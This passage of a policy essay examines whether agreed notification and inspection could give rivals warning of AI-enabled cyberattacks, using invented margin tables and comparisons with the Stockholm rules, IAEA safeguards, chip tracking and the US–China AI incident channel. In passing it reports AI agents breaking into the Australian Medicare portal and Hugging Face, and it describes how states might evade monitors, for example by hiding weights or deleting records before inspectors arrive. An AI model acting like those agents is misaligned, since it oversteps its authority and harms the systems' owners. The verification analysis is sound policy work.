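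Most of the disagreement arises because each side has a different kind of state in mind. A state that has finished the slow steps can attack within hours of deciding to, while one that has not will need months. The great powers are evidently trying to finish those steps, and they have reasons to do so even if they never attack anyone, since a connected model is also useful for logistics and defence. The remaining dispute is over how quickly a state can complete the last step, preparing access to targets. The experience of 2026 does not settle whether agents can do this in days when the targets are well defended. If they can, even a state with no earlier access would soon be ready.

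The usable margin depends heavily on the answer. All the figures in the next table are invented, but two are loosely based on the incidents. The 48 hours for detection is how long OpenAI said it needed to report the breach in New South Wales, and 96 hours is roughly how long Australian staff took to act on the email about Medicare.

| Invented case | Preparation | Detection | Decision | Response | Usable margin |
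|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker has finished the slow steps | 6 hours | 48 hours | 96 hours | 48 hours | −186 hours |
| Same, but the defender's AI shortens the response | 6 hours | 48 hours | 96 hours | 2 hours | −140 hours |
| Same, but AI also detects the attack and acts on standing orders | 6 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Attacker must still connect the model and prepare the target | 120 days | 60 days | 14 days | 30 days | 16 days |
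| Same, but the defender's AI shortens the response | 120 days | 60 days | 14 days | 10 days | 36 days |
| Same, but the defender notices nothing until the attack can begin | 120 days | 120 days | 14 days | 10 days | −24 days |

In the first case, the attacker needs six hours to change the model's instructions and start the copies. The defender needs two days to notice, four to decide and two to close the weak points in its networks:

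6 − 48 − 96 − 48 = −186 hours

The attack can begin more than a week before the defence is ready. AI that repairs the networks in two hours instead of 48 shortens that gap by less than two days, because most of the delay comes from noticing and deciding. In the slower case, the same kind of help cuts the response from 30 days to 10 and more than doubles a margin that was already positive. But this depends on the defender seeing the preparations while they are under way. A defender that sees nothing for 120 days is in nearly as bad a position as if the attacker had been ready from the start.

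A defender facing an attacker who is ready can get a positive margin only by speeding up everything, including the decision. In the third row it has one hour for that, so leaders must approve the response beforehand and software must carry it out. This seems reasonable if the response is to disconnect a server or change some passwords, since a mistake causes a few hours of inconvenience. Striking back at the supposed attacker on the same terms would be far more dangerous. When Russia mobilized in 1914, Germany had days to consider what it meant and still went to war. A defender with standing orders to retaliate within the hour could do so over an accident like the one at Hugging Face, eight or nine days before anyone knew whose agents were involved.

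## Could agreed notification create a warning window for AI?

Under the Stockholm rules, states were supposed to announce concentrations of troops, so an unannounced one was hard to explain as peaceful. Governments could try a similar rule for AI, but only for activities that outsiders can check. The easiest to check are large and slow: buying chips, building data centres, supplying them with power and training the biggest models.

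### What outsiders can see being built

Training a model means running the computation that sets its weights. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer plans a training run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations on 100,000 chips, each of which does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second:

10²⁷ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, the run draws 150 megawatts for nearly four months, about as much as 120,000 American homes use. Before the run starts, the developer has to order the chips, put up the buildings and get a grid connection, which can easily take longer than the run.

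Satellite pictures show the site's buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substation, from which analysts can estimate how much power it could draw and so roughly how many chips it could hold. Electricity records, where outsiders can get them, show whether the site is running. Neither shows what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors would struggle to identify a training run from power use alone if a well-funded state were trying to deceive them.

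Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory. A state might hide a data centre, or spread one training run over many small ones. The run in the example could in principle use twenty sites, each with 5,000 chips and drawing 7.5 megawatts. Each would be much less conspicuous than a single site drawing 150 megawatts.

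Even chips are getting harder to follow. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Chinese companies had also been renting chips in third countries, so a satellite picture of a data centre did not show who was using it. Washington has now restricted such rentals. Anews adds that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed itself and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

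Scher and Thiergart expected export controls to make monitoring easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries. That may be right for most of the world, but the controls are also encouraging a separate supply chain in China, and American officials will know less about chips that no American company designed or sold.

### New capability without a new training run

Even if governments could count every chip, they would mostly learn about next year's models. A large training run gives rivals warning of a more capable model, but it is poor evidence of an attack because, like a new data centre, it usually has a commercial purpose.

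The warning also comes too early, because it ends when training ends and the model becomes available for offensive use. Its owner can then retask it for an attack at any time, without another training run of comparable scale. A rival that has started no large training runs this year may be preparing an attack with last year's model. The first of the four premises, that an attack needs steps beyond the peacetime posture, therefore fails for large training runs.

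A state can also make an existing model more capable by giving it more inference compute. It can let the model work longer on each problem, or run many copies and keep the best result. If one attempt to break into a system has a 5 per cent chance of success, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 per cent

Real attempts are not independent, and a defender who notices the third failure may block the other 97. But the example shows how a state could make an unreliable tool fairly dependable by taking chips from other work. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), a professor at Western University in Canada, accepts this limit. He defends monitoring training runs for now, because they are visible and produce evidence before the model is finished. He calls them a warning indicator rather than a measure of capability, and expects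 governments will have to change what they monitor.

### The Stockholm rules in AI terms

Most of the Stockholm rules have a plausible counterpart for training runs. Hardly any has one for retasking.

| Stockholm rule | AI counterpart | For large training runs | For retasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | A number of operations or chips | Exists in domestic law | Fails, because attacks need not be large |
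| 42 days' notice | Notice before the run starts | Could be built | Fails, because the change may take hours |
| Annual calendar | A list of next year's largest runs | Could be built, at some cost in secrecy | Fails |
| Observers at large exercises | Outside evaluators working inside the developer | Two American companies have pledged it | Might help, if they can see how the model is used |
| Exception for alert exercises | Exemption for urgent work | Hardly necessary | Easy to write, but would cover almost everything |
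| Challenge inspection | Visit to a data centre, with access to records | Could start now for counting chips | Fails without records the operator cannot alter |

Governments have already set computing thresholds above which developers must report training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that point or learning that it will. In 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report training above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under such rules a government learns about companies in its own market, but an agreement between rivals would require each government to share that information with the other.

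The threshold would also need frequent revision. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given result every year (an invented rate), in three years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with an eighth of the operations, without having to announce it. The Stockholm thresholds went out of date more slowly, since 13,000 soldiers were about as dangerous in 1989 as in 1986. No threshold would work for retasking, because a chatbot with millions of customers may well use more inference compute than a serious hacking operation.

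Six weeks' notice of a large training run seems practical, because a developer has to reserve the chips well ahead. In the example, rivals would hear about the model 158 days before it was finished. Notice would work less well for retasking, because operators change their models' instructions all the time. Requiring states to announce every change would produce more notices than anyone could read. But if some changes were exempt, unannounced changes would be normal, and observers could infer nothing from them.

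Even for training runs, a breach would be weaker evidence of intent than it was in Europe, where a government that secretly massed tanks near a border probably wanted to invade or frighten someone. A company that trains a model in secret may only be hiding it from its competitors.

A calendar would have the same difficulty with business secrets. Companies already announce many new data centres to investors and local authorities years ahead, but they guard their training plans and change them often. A calendar could give only the approximate size and quarter of each training run. Developers might then list runs they don't intend to start, to keep the option open.

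The exception for alert exercises would be the hardest clause to adapt safely to AI. Cyber defenders would have at least as good a case for an exception as the generals had, because someone who learns of a flaw in a power company's software needs a model to work on it the same day. But finding the flaw is much the same job whether the model's owner wants to repair it or exploit it, so an exemption for urgent defensive work would also cover much of what an attacker does. In Europe, the exception depended on what the soldiers had known beforehand, which a defector might have revealed. Retasking a model may involve only a handful of people, so there may be fewer who could reveal that the exemption was misused.

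Challenge inspections fail for the simpler reason that inspectors would arrive too late. Under the Stockholm rules, inspectors could enter a country 36 hours after a request, which was too little time to hide a tank division. But an AI operator can stop a program, restore the old safeguards and delete the records within minutes. Inspectors would then find the right number of chips doing harmless work. A refusal would still look bad, but a state that had broken the agreement would have little reason to refuse.

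### What inspectors could check now

Some verification needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, count the chips and install cameras to ensure that none leave. Other methods would reduce the need for visits. Servers at known places could check roughly where a chip is by sending it signals and timing its replies. If a signal and its reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since no signal travels faster than light. But the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could have another machine reply instead.

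Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what they are used for. One approach is for data centres to keep a register of their work, let inspectors check it, and show that too little chip time is left over for a secret training run. One million monitored chips would provide 365 million chip-days a year, and the run in the example uses 11.6 million, or about 3.2 per cent. To rule out a single secret run in a year, inspectors would therefore have to verify nearly 97 per cent of the chips' work. They could repeat a sample of the declared work and check that the results match, but they would need a data centre that both governments trusted with their secrets, which does not yet exist.

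Another approach is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model answering questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to everything else. If the slow connection carried one megabyte a second, a figure chosen here for illustration, that would be plenty for text, but a group would need about 23 days to send out one full set of updates for a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each. The limit would also slow down anyone trying to copy the weights elsewhere.

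This would be good evidence that the chips were not part of a large training run, and it needs only small changes to existing equipment. However, it would do almost nothing to prevent an attack, because a hacking agent also sends its commands as text, so chips that can only run models can still be used offensively.

More ambitious tools would attach a secure processor to each chip to record its work or control which other chips it could connect to. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but that the vast majority of the methods they described needed years of research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, described six largely independent ways to check compliance, including monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes, but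 noted that many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested.

Checking how a state uses its models is harder still, because inspectors would need to know about every copy. One promising method, according to Scher and Thiergart, is to keep the weights inside one data centre with strong security and watch that data centre closely. A government that agreed to this would have to give up running the model on its own military networks, where it would be most useful in a war.

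### How often inspectors would have to look

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, faces a similar problem with short preparation times. It bases its inspection goals on conversion time, here the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates in its *Safeguards Glossary* assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, which would put it in much the same position as an attacker that has finished the slow steps with AI.

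| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals follow conversion time only roughly. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could have the parts ready before the next one. Governments accept this partly because few states hold plutonium metal and a state that did this would still face the consequences of being caught. So even the best-established inspection system does not guarantee warning for the fastest route.

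The same calculation works for AI. If an attacker begins just after an inspection, the longest safe interval is its preparation time minus the time the defender needs to analyse the results, decide and respond. Take an attacker that needs 120 days, and a defender that needs 10 days for analysis, 14 to decide and 30 to respond:

120 − 10 − 14 − 30 = 66 days

Inspections every two months would be enough. But if the attacker needs only six hours, and the defender's software can analyse in one hour, act on standing orders in another and finish in two more, inspectors would have to look every two hours, which in practice means continuous monitoring. If the defender's leaders need four days to decide, no inspection schedule would leave enough time to respond, even if sensors reported the change immediately.

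When inspections cannot be frequent enough, governments can try to make preparation take longer, as they did in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Before the agreement, Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, was an estimated two to three months. The negotiators aimed for at least a year. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from roughly 10 tonnes to 300 kilograms. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later rebuilt its programme. In February 2023, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, put the breakout time at about 12 days.

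The equivalent for AI would be to leave one of the slow steps undone. Two governments could agree not to connect their most capable models to weapons, or to keep the weights in monitored data centres with slow outside links, so that moving a copy took weeks. Such limits could create a warning window, which notice alone cannot. But the United States spent much of 2026 connecting models to its military networks, for logistics as well as combat, and would have to undo some of that work. The limits would also cover only the models that inspectors knew about, and a state could keep a second set of weights on a few disks, which is easier than copying a centrifuge hall.

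### What states would give away

Inspectors who can see enough to give warning can usually also see things unrelated to the agreement. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how this affects arms control by comparing 24 military technologies on two traits. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in other military work. Inspectors need closer access when uses are hard to tell apart, and that access reveals more unrelated information when the technology is highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe expected arms control to be hardest where both problems occurred together, and the record of the 24 technologies broadly fits.

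Missile silos are among the easy cases, because they are large, fixed and obviously military. Biological weapons are among the hard ones, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and often sits in a factory full of trade secrets. An AI model looks even harder than a fermenter, both because the same weights serve civilian and military work and because the companies that train them supply whole economies. Daley places chips and data centres between silos and fermenters, because a cluster of thousands of chips is a physical installation but may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the army at the same time.

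Daley examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and prohibit undeclared ones. Companies would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if they didn't match. He worries most about timing, because the agreement would give "information, not a warning" if it exposed a secret run only after the developer had trained and copied the model.

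The 116-day run shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the secretariat compares records every 90 days and needs another 30 to resolve a discrepancy. If the run starts just after a comparison, the secretariat identifies it on day 120, four days after the model is finished. With monthly comparisons and 10 days to resolve doubts, it would know by day 40. A rival that needed 14 days to decide and 30 to respond would then have a usable margin:

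116 − 40 − 14 − 30 = 32 days

But more frequent checks would reveal more, because a regular series of reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's computers are and how fast it could mobilize them in a crisis. AI makes this worse because a government can store the reports and analyse them later with better models. Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access. Soviet and American officials had the same dispute over inspectors in 1958.

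Technical experts cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven, but both figures were political judgments. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors. Daley would reduce the problem with monitoring that lets the inspected state check exactly what inspectors collected and kept. He admits that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile government.

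He also sets out when two rivals would want such an agreement. Both would have to expect AI development to continue. Neither could believe that a small, temporary lead would turn into a lasting monopoly, because if a lead could be decisive, the state in front would not want to give warning. And having to catch up in an emergency would have to hurt them more than secrecy helped them.

The first condition seems to hold. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen. *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, reports that leading Chinese advisers have rejected American calls for a slowdown. The second condition is doubtful. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that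 American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that China was probably many years behind in chips. A government that believes this has less reason to share its training schedule. There is little public evidence on the third condition.

### Outside evaluators and the US–China channel

The closest AI equivalent to foreign observers at a military exercise is a promise by two companies to have outside evaluators work inside them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with good access could see a training run in progress, and might notice agents misbehaving sooner than OpenAI did that summer.

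The evaluators would be much less useful to a rival state. The Stockholm observers were foreign officers who reported to their own governments, but China would have little reason to trust evaluators admitted by American companies. The pledge also concerns what happens inside the companies, so if the armed forces run a copy of a model on a classified network, evaluators at the developer's offices may never learn what it does there. Their work could still help later by showing how much access an evaluator needs and what else that access exposes.

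The most concrete step between governments came in September, when Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, announced an agreement to hold a regular dialogue on AI and create a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence." Officials had already held a first exchange that month as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

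Bessent, who led the American side, has described the channel as an emergency line. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* that he hoped to agree on the main risks, including runaway agents and attacks by non-state groups. In November he said he expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

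Notification under the Stockholm rules meant announcing an activity before it began, whereas a government would use an incident channel to report something that had already gone wrong. Such a report could still prevent a war. In the case Schneier imagined, where the agents that broke into Hugging Face come from a Chinese company, an early call from Beijing might keep Washington from overreacting.

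But Beijing would first have to discover the incident itself. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover that its own agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal, so even an honest government could give notice late. A government could also use the line to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. It gives up little by sending such a message, so an American official should give the message more weight if it comes with records that investigators can check, or if it arrives before anyone has noticed the break-in.

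As of 17 November, the US and Chinese governments had not said publicly what counted as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. Some Chinese experts might welcome such criteria. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has suggested mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation, although he opposes slowing AI down.

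Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

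An agreement to require human approval for attacks would be very hard to monitor, because an outsider cannot see whether a person or a program gave an order. It would not lengthen preparation much either, since a person can approve an attack in minutes. If both sides kept to it, though, it would rule out standing orders that let software launch a major retaliation on its own.

The November exchange was supposed to fill in some of the details. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that the two sides had confirmed they would meet on the 27th. Neither government seems to have since confirmed that the meeting took place or published an account of it.
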